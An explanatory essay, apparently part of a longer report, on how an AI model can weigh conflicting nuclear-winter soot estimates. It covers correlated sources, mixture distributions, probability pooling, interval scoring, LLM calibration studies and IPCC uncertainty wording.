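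In the 1980s Sagan, Turco and Crutzen assumed that 75 to 90 per cent of the smoke from a nuclear war would escape the rain, because oily soot should repel water. The Rutgers group's later figure for India and Pakistan was 80 per cent. The Kuwait smoke took up water, which is a reason to doubt that figure. The evidence is not decisive, because nobody could explain at the time why the smoke took up water, and crude oil is not the mixture of timber and plastic that burns in a city.

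The outcome in Kuwait counts more against the forecasters' judgment than against their theory, because it is weak evidence about firestorms. The wells were hundreds of separate fires that burned for months, while a firestorm releases its heat over several square kilometres within hours. Turco put the smoke at less than 1 per cent of what a full nuclear war would produce. Scouras and colleagues also report that observations have shown self-lofting, in which smoke rises as it absorbs sunlight, though scientists still understand the process poorly.

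It is also hard to say how much this record should affect our trust in today's research groups. Turco co-wrote the 2007 paper behind the Rutgers figure of 5 Tg, so his mistake about Kuwait counts slightly against that figure. Livermore's success counts slightly in favour of its 2020 study, which different people carried out on a different kind of fire. Los Alamos gets no credit for sharing the sceptics' general outlook, because someone who always predicts a small effect would have been right about Kuwait but would be wrong about a war that caused a famine.

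### Many papers, one soot estimate

Scouras and colleagues found that most studies of a war between India and Pakistan agree with the Rutgers group, but these studies are not all independent. The Rutgers papers of 2007 and 2019 and a European study by Stenke and colleagues all based the burned area per bomb on Hiroshima and estimated the fuel from the number of inhabitants. Studies that assume an amount of soot usually take it from earlier papers. An AI system that counted papers would conclude that Los Alamos is probably wrong without accounting for these shared assumptions.

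Goldman shows why such agreement can be worth nothing. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be the events that two experts endorse it. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction measures how much evidence the second expert adds. If she would repeat the first expert's view just as readily when it was false as when it was true, the fraction is 1 and she adds none. This holds even if she agrees with him only 40 per cent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether he is right or wrong.

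Suppose that H is "the 100-bomb war would send about 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere", and that an AI model initially gives H a probability of 50 per cent. One team estimates the soot from fuel and fire data and gets 5 Tg, a result three times as likely if H is true as if it is false. The model should raise its probability to 75 per cent. Four more papers then adopt the 5 Tg figure and calculate its effects on rice, fish, ozone and sea ice.

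| How the model counts the five papers | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| As five separate confirmations | 3⁵ = 243 | 99.6% |
| As one estimate and four repetitions | 3 | 75% |
| As one estimate and four light checks, each worth 1.1 | 3 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.4 | 81% |

All the figures are invented, but the size of the error is realistic for anyone who multiplies without checking where the soot estimate came from. The model would dismiss the Los Alamos position as fringe at 99.6 per cent but report a live dispute at 75 per cent.

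The four later papers are still useful as evidence for other claims. A study that assumes 5 Tg of soot, for example, is evidence about what that much soot would do to rice. Two papers can model the climate independently while relying on the same soot estimate, so independent sources have to be counted separately for each step. The same rule applies to the 2018 paper and 2019 reply from Los Alamos, which rely on one fire simulation and should not count as two sources.

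Language models are prone to this mistake because they learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, so a statement that appears in many forms influences them more than one that appears once. Papers repeat the 5 Tg figure from earlier papers, and press releases and news stories then repeat it too. Developers remove many exact copies from the training text, but a newspaper's paraphrase looks like new material because nothing in it shows that it relies on the same calculation. Searching the web doesn't solve the problem, since ten results can all trace back to one press release. The remedy is to trace each figure back to whoever first estimated it and count the original estimates.

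### An attempt to measure expert opinion

*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* tried to measure opinion across a whole field. It collected 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and specialists refined the groups into nine rival explanations. A language model, guided by 25 worked examples, then scored each paper from 0 to 5 for its support of each explanation. It found that 5,446 papers supported at least one.

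The researchers took a sample of 50 papers, reworded the instructions and abstracts, varied the model's randomness, and swapped in other models. The scores kept roughly the same order, with the largest differences between models. This is good evidence that language models can read a technical literature consistently, but weaker evidence that they read it correctly, because all five models came from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes.

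The researchers also knew that a raw count would mislead. Papers on one family of materials, the cuprates, outnumber the rest, so they analysed each family separately. In another analysis, they multiplied each paper's score by its citation count and gave less weight to older techniques, with a technique from 1986 counting about a seventh as much as one from 2026. This weighting shifted support towards some explanations, such as those involving waves of electric charge in the cuprates.

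This weighting could worsen the double counting in the case of nuclear winter. The paper that first estimated 5 Tg would gain weight from every study that reused the figure, and each of those studies would also be counted separately. The method also can't distinguish supportive citations from critical ones, so Robock's criticism of Reisner's study would increase that study's weight. The researchers acknowledge these limits, writing that scientific truth requires consistency with established facts "rather than frequency or visibility in the literature". A map of opinion made this way could help a model find the rival positions, as long as the model doesn't treat the most common one as the most probable.

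### Who is the contrarian?

A contrarian denies something that is widely held or well supported, so the label depends on the claim. The Los Alamos scientists are the contrarians by a count of papers, but Ross would say that the Rutgers group is the challenger when measured by influence on nuclear policy. Martin had already observed in 1988 that the scientists who predicted nuclear winter had most of the scientific prestige but were also outsiders challenging the strategists who normally advised governments about weapons.

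Neither description settles how an AI model should treat the Los Alamos study. No finding about how much soot would rise from burning cities in South Asia is secure enough that disputing it would make someone a contrarian. *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of many dangers, reports the famine estimates of Xia's team and the Los Alamos result together, as a disagreement between teams of modellers. That is fair, but it would be fairer to add that the teams modelled different wars.

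The claim that nuclear winter is a hoax deserves less weight than the work of Reisner's team. In an article for the Independent Institute, a critic who debated Sagan on *Nightline* calls the theory "politics disguised as science" and says the scientists behind it contrived their assumptions to get the result they wanted. He adds that the smoke from Kuwait rained out after a few days, and that water vapour from the explosions would form clouds and cause a "nuclear summer". Reisner's team modelled one war, published its settings, reran the simulation when critics objected, and partly conceded the point about water. The hoax claim covers every possible war and relies largely on accusations about scientists' motives. Critics could make those accusations just as easily if the soot estimates were right, so the claim is very weak evidence that the estimates are wrong.

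Some claims at the other extreme also go beyond the evidence. Martin criticised a 1983 paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues for raising the possibility of human extinction in its summary and conclusion without discussing it in the text. His counterexample was Tasmania, an island far to the south with hydroelectric power, a modest population and many sheep. A user who says any nuclear war would kill everyone is at least as far from the published research as one who cites Los Alamos.

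If a model can't tell which position a user holds, it can ask what she thinks 5 Tg of soot in the upper atmosphere would do. A user who accepts that the soot would cool the climate but doubts that it would get there is taking a side in a dispute among specialists. If she thinks the soot would have no effect wherever it went, she is disputing a result that research groups at Rutgers and Los Alamos both obtained, and the model should tell her so.

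## Putting numbers on estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

A language model may still need to give the user a number after deciding how far to trust each research group. For the 100-bomb war between India and Pakistan, the Rutgers figure for soot high in the atmosphere is 5 Tg and the Los Alamos figure is 0.2 Tg. Averaging the two, as most people would, hides the disagreement, and because one figure is 25 times the other, the result depends heavily on the type of average.

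### Two averages and a mixture

The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is (5 + 0.2) / 2 = 2.6 Tg, and the geometric mean is √(5 × 0.2) = 1 Tg. Neither group predicts either value. The arithmetic mean also depends almost entirely on the larger estimate. If the Los Alamos figure were a hundred times smaller, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 2.6 to 2.5 Tg, while the geometric mean would fall from 1 to 0.1 Tg.

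A mixture keeps both estimates and gives each a probability. Let f_R(s) and f_L(s) be the probability distributions for an amount of soot s if the Rutgers group or the Los Alamos group is right, and let w be the weight on Rutgers. The mixture is

$$f(s) = w\,f_R(s) + (1-w)\,f_L(s)$$

It has one peak near 0.2 Tg, another near 5 Tg, and little between them.

The geometric mean works well when several people estimate the same quantity and their guesses are too high or too low by similar factors, so the errors cancel. If twenty engineers guessed the mass of timber in a district of Karachi, some might guess a third of the true amount and others three times as much. A few very high guesses would pull up the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean would be close to the truth. The two soot figures, however, come from different assumptions. Los Alamos simulated a fire with little fuel in dry air,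 while the Rutgers group assumed dense fuel and let rain remove only a fifth of the soot. Averaging the results doesn't cancel an error in either set of assumptions.

A mixture is the right choice when the estimates rest on rival assumptions and nobody knows which are true. The arithmetic mean is still useful in that case, because the expected value of a mixture is the weighted arithmetic mean of its parts. It is the right number for a long-run average, but not for predicting what will probably happen.

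Each group's estimate is also uncertain. Suppose, using invented widths, that each group's 90 per cent range runs from half to double its central estimate, giving 0.1 to 0.4 Tg for Los Alamos and 2.5 to 10 Tg for Rutgers. With equal weights, the mixture's 90 per cent interval is about 0.12 to 8.6 Tg. The range from 0.4 to 2.5 Tg lies in the middle of that interval but has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing the true value. An AI system that reports only "0.12 to 8.6 Tg" will leave most users thinking that the middle is the most likely part. It would do better to give two ranges and the weight on each.

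The mixture may need a third peak. If moist air carries the Los Alamos soot higher, the amount that stays up depends on rain and could fall between the two estimates. This makes 1 Tg a reasonable possibility for a physical reason, not because it lies halfway between the estimates on a logarithmic scale.

The statistical case against mixtures is serious. Forecasters can instead average quantiles, taking the mean of the distributions' 5th percentiles, for example, and doing the same for every other percentile. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares the methods on two bell curves centred on 1 and 3. Averaging the probabilities gives two peaks, while averaging the quantiles gives a single peak that moves between the centres as the weights change. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that quantile averaging gives the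 same mean as a mixture but a more confident forecast, and that comparisons have tended to favour it. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that if every forecaster states a realistic amount of uncertainty, a mixture of their forecasts is wider than it should be.

That proof matters less here, because two narrow distributions centred on 0.2 and 5 Tg can hardly both be realistic about the same war. At least one group must be overconfident or describing a different kind of fire. Averaging the quantiles of the two soot distributions on a logarithmic scale would produce a single narrow peak at 1 Tg, which is the geometric mean again with a range around it.

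### Combining probabilities

Experts may also disagree about the probability of a definite claim, such as "this war would cool the planet by at least 1 °C". *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes two standard ways to combine their estimates. A linear pool takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

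If one expert says 10 per cent and another says 1 per cent, the linear pool gives 5.5 per cent. The odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, whose geometric mean is about 1 to 30, so the logarithmic pool gives 3.2 per cent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this example to argue for the linear pool when a listener knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which expert to trust.

The logarithmic pool does better when experts have different pieces of evidence that both count. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, there is a monster under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each expert therefore gives the third bed a probability of just under 50 per cent, and so does a linear pool. But anyone who knows about both searches should be nearly sure it is under the third bed. A logarithmic pool with equal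 weights gives that bed about 95 per cent.

Disagreement about soot is partly of each kind. A fuel survey and a plume simulation are separate pieces of evidence, so a model should combine what they imply. But when one group thinks rain removes 20 per cent of the soot and another thinks it might remove most of it, at most one of them is right about a given fire, which favours the linear pool. The logarithmic pool is also dangerous when the possible harm is very large, because one expert's reckless denial could remove a famine from a government's plans. If one expert says 10 per cent and another says one in a billion, the logarithmic pool gives about 1 in 95,000, while the linear pool still gives 5 per cent.

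### What a food planner can do with the mixture

In their famine study, Xia's team estimates that 5 Tg of soot would leave 255 million people without food if international food trade stopped. The example below assumes that 0.2 Tg would leave almost nobody without food. Its weights are illustrative, and no research group has proposed them.

| Weight on 5 Tg | Expected soot (Tg) | Expected number without food | More likely outcome |
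|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 51 million | Almost nobody |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 128 million | Neither |
| 0.8 | 4.04 | 204 million | 255 million |

A planner dividing a budget among nuclear winter, crop disease and volcanic eruptions can compare them by multiplying each expected toll by the chance that the event happens. The table also shows how much the expected number depends on the weight, since each percentage point adds 2.55 million people.

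The expected number is a bad guide to how much food to store. If the Rutgers estimate gets a weight of 0.2, a planner who stored enough for 51 million people would have far too much if Los Alamos was right, and would leave 204 million hungry if Rutgers was right. If each person's store costs the same and does the same good, either all the stores are worth buying or none are, so the planner should store food for all 255 million people or for nobody.

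She doesn't need to know the weight, w, exactly to decide between them. Suppose a store costs a thousandth of the value of the harm it would prevent, and the chance of this war during the life of the store is 1 per cent. The store is then worth buying if 0.01 × w is greater than 0.001, or w is above 0.1. Somebody who puts the weight at 0.2 and somebody who puts it at 0.8 disagree greatly about the science, but with these invented figures they should both buy the store.

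The mixture also has hidden assumptions. The "almost nobody" estimate at 0.2 Tg holds only if food trade continues, and a nuclear war could frighten exporting countries into stopping food exports even after a normal harvest. A more careful mixture would include that outcome separately, with its own weight.

### Whether the groups' models can be blended

Stan Pinsent, Michael Hinge and Vasco Grilo, analysts who study global catastrophes, argued online about how to combine the Rutgers and Los Alamos results for larger wars. Hinge co-wrote the 2024 study of how food production could adapt to a nuclear winter.

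Pinsent used a single smooth distribution on a logarithmic scale for the soot from the 100-bomb war, with 0.0044 Tg as the 5th percentile and 5 Tg as the 95th. After allowing for the number of bombs and the share that would hit cities, Pinsent found that about 20 per cent of large nuclear wars would cool the land by at least 1 °C and 1 per cent by at least 4 °C. Pinsent set the low end by reducing the Los Alamos figure of 0.2 Tg, because only part of the soot reaches the stratosphere. But that figure already leaves out soot below 12 kilometres, so the reduction seems to count the same loss twice. A better reason for going so low is that the Los Alamos team thought its rate of soot production was 10 to 100 times too high, which would put the figure between 0.002 and 0.02 Tg. Pinsent found much more cooling when the low end was 0.5 Tg.

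Hinge objected that the two groups disagree about a nearly yes-or-no question, whether the bombs would start firestorms, and that blending their estimates into one smooth distribution hides this. Hinge estimated that Pinsent's distribution implied an average of 0.7 Tg of soot from the 100-bomb war, which leans heavily towards "no firestorms". Hinge wanted Pinsent to estimate the chance of firestorms first and then use it to weight the soot estimates. Pinsent agreed that firestorms were the main question but could not find a fair way to derive that chance from the evidence.

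Grilo disputed that crux. In the Los Alamos runs, about 6 per cent of the soot rose above 12 kilometres whether or not a firestorm formed, so knowing that one had formed would not help estimate how much soot went up. Hinge replied that such a weak plume does not fit what people saw at Hiroshima, where the smoke rose very high. Hinge later gave the Los Alamos results even less weight because the simulations left out water.

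Hinge is right about the structure of the problem, because a smooth curve puts most of its probability on values that neither group's assumptions produce. Grilo's objection shows that dividing the mixture by firestorms alone works poorly. It would be better to divide it by how much soot the fuel produces and how much of that soot rain removes, because the remaining disagreement depends on those steps.

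Grilo's estimate shows how much the method of averaging can matter. Grilo adjusted each group's results, took the geometric mean of the soot per kiloton, and estimated that the climate effects of a large nuclear war would starve 392 million people. Putting all the weight on Los Alamos would multiply that estimate by 0.121, to about 47 million, while putting it all on Rutgers would multiply it by 8.27, to about 3.2 billion. Giving each of those two outcomes a 50% probability produces an expected toll of about 1.6 billion, four times Grilo's figure, from the same two studies with the same equal weights.

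Grilo later acknowledged that the geometric mean estimates the median of such a distribution, not its mean, and that using the mean would make the soot estimate about 2.3 times as large. Grilo also thought that another part of the calculation probably erred in the opposite direction. But the mean of a wide distribution can be misleading too. If a smooth curve for the 100-bomb war has 0.2 and 5 Tg as its 5th and 95th percentiles, its mean is 1.6 Tg. If those values are the 25th and 75th percentiles instead, the mean is about 17 Tg, nearly three times as much soot as the Rutgers group thinks the fires would produce in the first place. A model that fits a curve to two estimates should check that the top of the curve is physically possible.

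For a full war between Russia and NATO, Hinge's own estimate was 20 to 50 Tg, from roughly 200 to 750 firestorms, with average global cooling of about 2 to 6 °C two to three years later. That is well below the 150 Tg in the most severe Rutgers scenario but still enough to ruin harvests in much of the world. Hinge described the estimate as highly uncertain and based it on best guesses about fuel and about the share of bombs that would start firestorms. Hinge also worked out a smaller case, in which 250 bombs of 100 kilotons burn separate urban areas:

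| Soot in the stratosphere (Tg) | Every bomb starts a firestorm | Half of them do | None does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers fuel estimate | 37 | 19.9 | 2.9 |
| Less fuel burned | 19.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

The middle column could easily mislead a model. If each of the 250 bombs had an independent 50 per cent chance of starting a firestorm, about half of them would start one. With the Rutgers fuel estimate, the total would fall between about 18 and 22 Tg in 95 wars out of 100, so 19.9 Tg would be an excellent forecast. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that modern cities can sustain firestorms at all, the total will be either about 37 or about 2.9 Tg. The average is still 19.9 Tg, but neither outcome is close to it. The truth is probably between these cases, because weather and building materials differ from city to city, while a mistake about how soot forms would affect the estimate for every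 city.

### How to score an interval

When the answer to a question is known, researchers can score the interval a model gives for it. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. A forecaster's 90 per cent intervals should contain it 90 per cent of the time. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the questions could also reach 90 per cent, by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one.

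The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, also charges for width. For quantities that span many orders of magnitude, researchers apply it to logarithms. If the stated interval runs from l to u, the true value is y, and the interval should miss with probability α, the score is

$$(\ln u - \ln l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(\ln l - \ln y)\ \text{if } y<l\ \ + \frac{2}{\alpha}(\ln y - \ln u)\ \text{if } y>u$$

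Each penalty applies only when its condition holds, and lower scores are better. For a 90 per cent interval, α is 0.1, so a miss adds 20 times its distance from the interval to the score. If one forecaster says 0.1 to 10 Tg, another says 0.5 to 2 Tg, and the truth is 1 Tg, they score 4.6 and 1.4, so the narrower range does better. If the truth is 5 Tg, the first still scores 4.6 but the second scores 19.7. Forecasters get the best average score by stating the range they really believe, without exaggerating their confidence or doubt.

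A central 90 per cent interval can still omit a catastrophic outcome, because it leaves out 5 per cent of the probability at each end. If a model gives 5 Tg a weight of 0.04, a correctly calculated interval will cover only the low peak, and the user will not learn of a 4 per cent chance that 255 million people go without food.

The log score avoids this by judging the whole distribution. It is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. With density measured on a logarithmic scale, the equal mixture from earlier scores about 0.7 if the truth is 0.2 or 5 Tg, while a single peak at 1 Tg with the same factor-of-two width scores 7.4. If the truth is 1 Tg, the mixture scores 7.4 and the single peak scores 0.1. Because the penalty for a surprising result is so large, a sensible forecaster would add a broad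 third component to the mixture to cover the gap between the peaks, even if no theory predicts a value there.

### How often models' ranges contain the answer

Language models usually state ranges that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) with FermiEval, a set of questions answered to the nearest power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. They tested small, inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models' 99 per cent intervals contained the answer only about 65 per cent of the time.

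Asking for more confidence barely changed how often the ranges contained the true value. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 90 per cent intervals, 63 per cent of them contained it, compared with 59 per cent when they asked for 95 per cent intervals and 64 per cent when they asked for 99. A user who asks such a model for a range it is "almost certain" of may therefore get one that is no more likely to be right than if they had asked for a likely range.

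Their proposed explanation is a "perception tunnel", in which a model has a broad distribution over possible answers but each reply draws on only part of it, and that part changes between replies. If that is correct, one reply about the 100-bomb war could cover only the high peak and the next only the low one. Collecting many replies and taking the outer percentiles of their lower and upper bounds would then recover the full range. But the evidence for the hypothesis is mainly that coverage stops rising, which other mechanisms could also cause.

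Larger and newer models did better in 2026, but their 90 per cent intervals still contained the true answer less than 90 per cent of the time. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 numerical questions about events after their training data ended, and let them search a collection of news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with intervals that contained the true answer 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for DeepSeek v3.2. Newer models generally beat their predecessors from the same company, so models released since then may have closed some of the gap.

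The models' ranges were less likely to contain the true answer when it was large, which is worrying for casualty estimates. Most models had coverage above 80 per cent when the true answer was between 1 and 10. When it was above 100,000, most were below 65 per cent and several were below 50. Qin and Andriushchenko also found that models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so the ranges carry some information about uncertainty even though they are too narrow.

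Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much worse results with statistics about populations, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. More reasoning did not consistently improve the results, though it usually helped a little in Qin and Andriushchenko's test. In a small trial, web search made the more accurate models worse. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of cause and effect in data analysis, also found that every model's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value less than 95 per cent of the time.

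Models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated how likely their answers were to fall within a given distance of the truth. With a generous margin of 20 years, they were 80.5 per cent confident on average and right 92 per cent of the time. As the margin narrowed, they became overconfident, because their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. In both cases, models seem to adjust their confidence too little for the difficulty of the question, and estimating the soot from a nuclear war is very difficult.

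Researchers can correct intervals that are too narrow with conformal prediction. They ask a model many questions with known answers, measure how far the answers fall outside its intervals, and widen new intervals by enough to reach the desired coverage. Hobor and colleagues typically had to make the intervals two to five times as wide. In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to 99 per cent and cut the interval score by 54 per cent. But the coverage guarantee holds only if the new question resembles the ones used for the correction, and there is no set of nuclear wars with known soot emissions to use. A widening factor from other subjects is therefore a reason to distrust a model's first interval for nuclear winter, but it can't be used to calculate the right one.

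### 241 models and one answer

A model's own range may be too narrow, and comparing several models may not reveal this. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Each model also had to give a 90 per cent interval for its estimate, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk repeated each query five times at every reasoning setting the model offered.

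| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. Newer models agreed more closely with each other than older ones did, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points for models released on or after 5 March 2026 and 5.5 for those released earlier. The newer models did not give higher estimates.

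A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0 per cent at the lowest prices to 13.2 per cent at the highest, and expensive models tend to be more capable. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate but raised the top of the interval, which was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum setting than at medium. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88 per cent of answers, and competition between developers or countries in 10 per cent.

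The researchers' answers show that informed opinion has not settled near 10 per cent, but somebody who asked ten of these models would probably get ten similar numbers and conclude that it had. Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped further by developers' alignment training. About 18 per cent of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or similar sources, though such sources may also have influenced answers whose explanations didn't mention them.

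Averaging alone could produce this much agreement. If each model reported the average of a separate random sample of 25 researchers' answers, the standard deviation across models would be 23.0 / √25 = 4.6 percentage points, the same as Kauk found. Nothing suggests that models do this, but the example illustrates how summaries can agree closely even when the people they summarise disagree widely. A model that had read all the researchers' answers could reasonably give one central estimate. That estimate would mislead the user only if the model left out how far the answers ranged, or if the user counted several models as independent experts.

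Kauk considers another explanation, that models are starting to understand their own abilities and are converging on a better-founded estimate. More expensive models give higher estimates, which would fit this explanation, but price is only a rough measure of capability, and newer models may be converging because they share more training text. Testing models trained without the published estimates would help to separate the explanations.

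The study used one English prompt and default settings, and reached the models through a single service. The models may have seen the survey question and its results in training, and Kauk cautions that their outputs are not beliefs. Only about half of the variation between single answers came from stable differences between models and settings. The rest came from chance differences between runs, so Kauk averaged five runs. These limitations do not weaken the main comparison much, though a differently worded prompt could move the models' shared answer away from 10 per cent.

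Kauk's result is about AI, and models might agree less about soot. But models trained on the same nuclear winter papers could also converge, either on the often repeated 5 Tg or on a compromise near 1 Tg. A user who gets the same figure from three chatbots should ask each which research group produced it.

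## Wording the answer

Once a model has a range and perhaps a credence, it has to word them so that users understand them correctly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has written rules for the same task because its reports combine findings of very different strength.

### Likelihood and confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to keep likelihood apart from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, which authors can express in fixed terms:

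| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is a judgement about how well the evidence supports a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. It has five levels, from very low to very high. It isn't a probability. Someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but low confidence in an estimate that a bombed city has a 50 per cent chance of producing a firestorm.

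If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so rather than choose a confidence level. They should also judge a cause and its effect separately, especially if the effect would be severe and fairly certain once the cause occurred. Nuclear winter fits that description well. Using the invented 90 per cent from earlier, a model following these rules could write: "If 5 million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere, the planet would very likely cool by at least 1 °C. There is limited evidence and low agreement on whether a war with 100 small bombs would send up that much soot."

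Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. An AI system that cannot estimate how likely rain is to remove most of the soot should therefore say so instead of using that phrase.

Read strictly, the IPCC's rules don't let a model give its own probability for the disputed step, because they reserve probabilities for findings that deserve high confidence. That makes sense for the IPCC, since readers take its numbers as the finding of a whole panel. A model answering one person can give one if it says that the estimate is its own and that the evidence is thin.

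It should give that estimate in figures. The invented range of 18 to 54 per cent for cooling from a 150-warhead war covers parts of both "unlikely" and "about as likely as not", so no single term fits it. Readers also interpret the terms differently. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people may adjust their reading of a term to the size of the consequences, so "unlikely" may not mean the same about a famine as about rain. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reviews research which found that people's readings of IPCC terms were strongly linked to their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. *Confident, likely, or both* describes criticism that IPCC authors applied the IPCC's uncertainty language unevenly in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between its scales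 remain unclear.

Figures are also subject to framing, since a 10 per cent chance of dying sounds worse than a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both framings. For the 150-warhead war, an answer would then also include the chance of less than a degree of cooling, which is 46 to 82 per cent.

### What stated uncertainty does to trust

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear losing their audience's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people, and a fifth on the BBC News website, that tested whether this fear is justified.

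In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The third saw the number and a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the vague sentence lowered trust by a statistically significant amount.

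Across the four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. A range barely changed trust in the people behind the number (0.03), and a vague sentence lowered it slightly (0.21). On the BBC website, 1,531 readers rated a live article about unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure about as much as those who saw only "3.9%".

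Some of the smaller results are also useful for wording an answer. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no less certain than readers who saw "116,000" did, so the word "estimated" in "an estimated 5 billion deaths" does not warn readers that the number is uncertain. Halving or doubling the width of a range also made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. A user who reads "0.2 to 5 million tonnes of soot" may not notice how wide the range is unless the model adds that the upper figure is 25 times the lower one.

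In one experiment, giving only a range lowered trust in the number, but giving a central figure with a range around it did not. Neither research group predicts a middle value for the soot, so it is still better to give both groups' figures, even if this makes the user slightly more doubtful.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and one version added a range of 10 to 34 per cent. The range slightly reduced trust in the number but did not change trust in its source. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, found similarly small effects for projected deaths. The second study is relevant to nuclear winter because every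 death toll for one describes a future that may never happen.

These ranges were all narrower than the one for soot, and the sources were statisticians and officials, not chatbots. So applying the results to a language model is only a reasonable guess.

### When the uncertainty comes from experts who disagree

Hearing that experts contradict each other may affect people differently from seeing a numerical range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications, with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments that presented disagreement, and disagreement never had a beneficial main effect. Numerical ranges and probabilities had beneficial effects or none. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (2019) reports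 the same researchers' experiment with 2,247 Americans, in which disagreement sometimes did slight harm and other kinds of uncertainty did none.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), a newer analysis that combined effect sizes from 43 articles, makes the contrast look much weaker. Disagreement lowered people's attitudes towards the message by 0.12 standard deviations, and technical uncertainty, such as a range, lowered them by 0.15. Neither affected credibility. Part of the conflict may come from differences in how researchers classify uncertain statements. Gustafson and Rice count the vague sentence that van der Bles and colleagues used as an admission of missing knowledge, while Guo and colleagues treat similar sentences as technical uncertainty.

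The effects are small in either case. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. So a developer has little reason to make a model hide the dispute about soot. A slight loss of support for an estimate is not obviously harmful either, since people should rely on it less once they learn it is uncertain.

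The way a model describes the disagreement may still matter. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites work in which half of the experts linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and half denied the link. People found the source less credible than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. A model can honestly report such agreement when rival researchers share a view of what they don't know. Both sides of the 2019 exchange, for example, accepted that water in the smoke plume mattered and needed attention.

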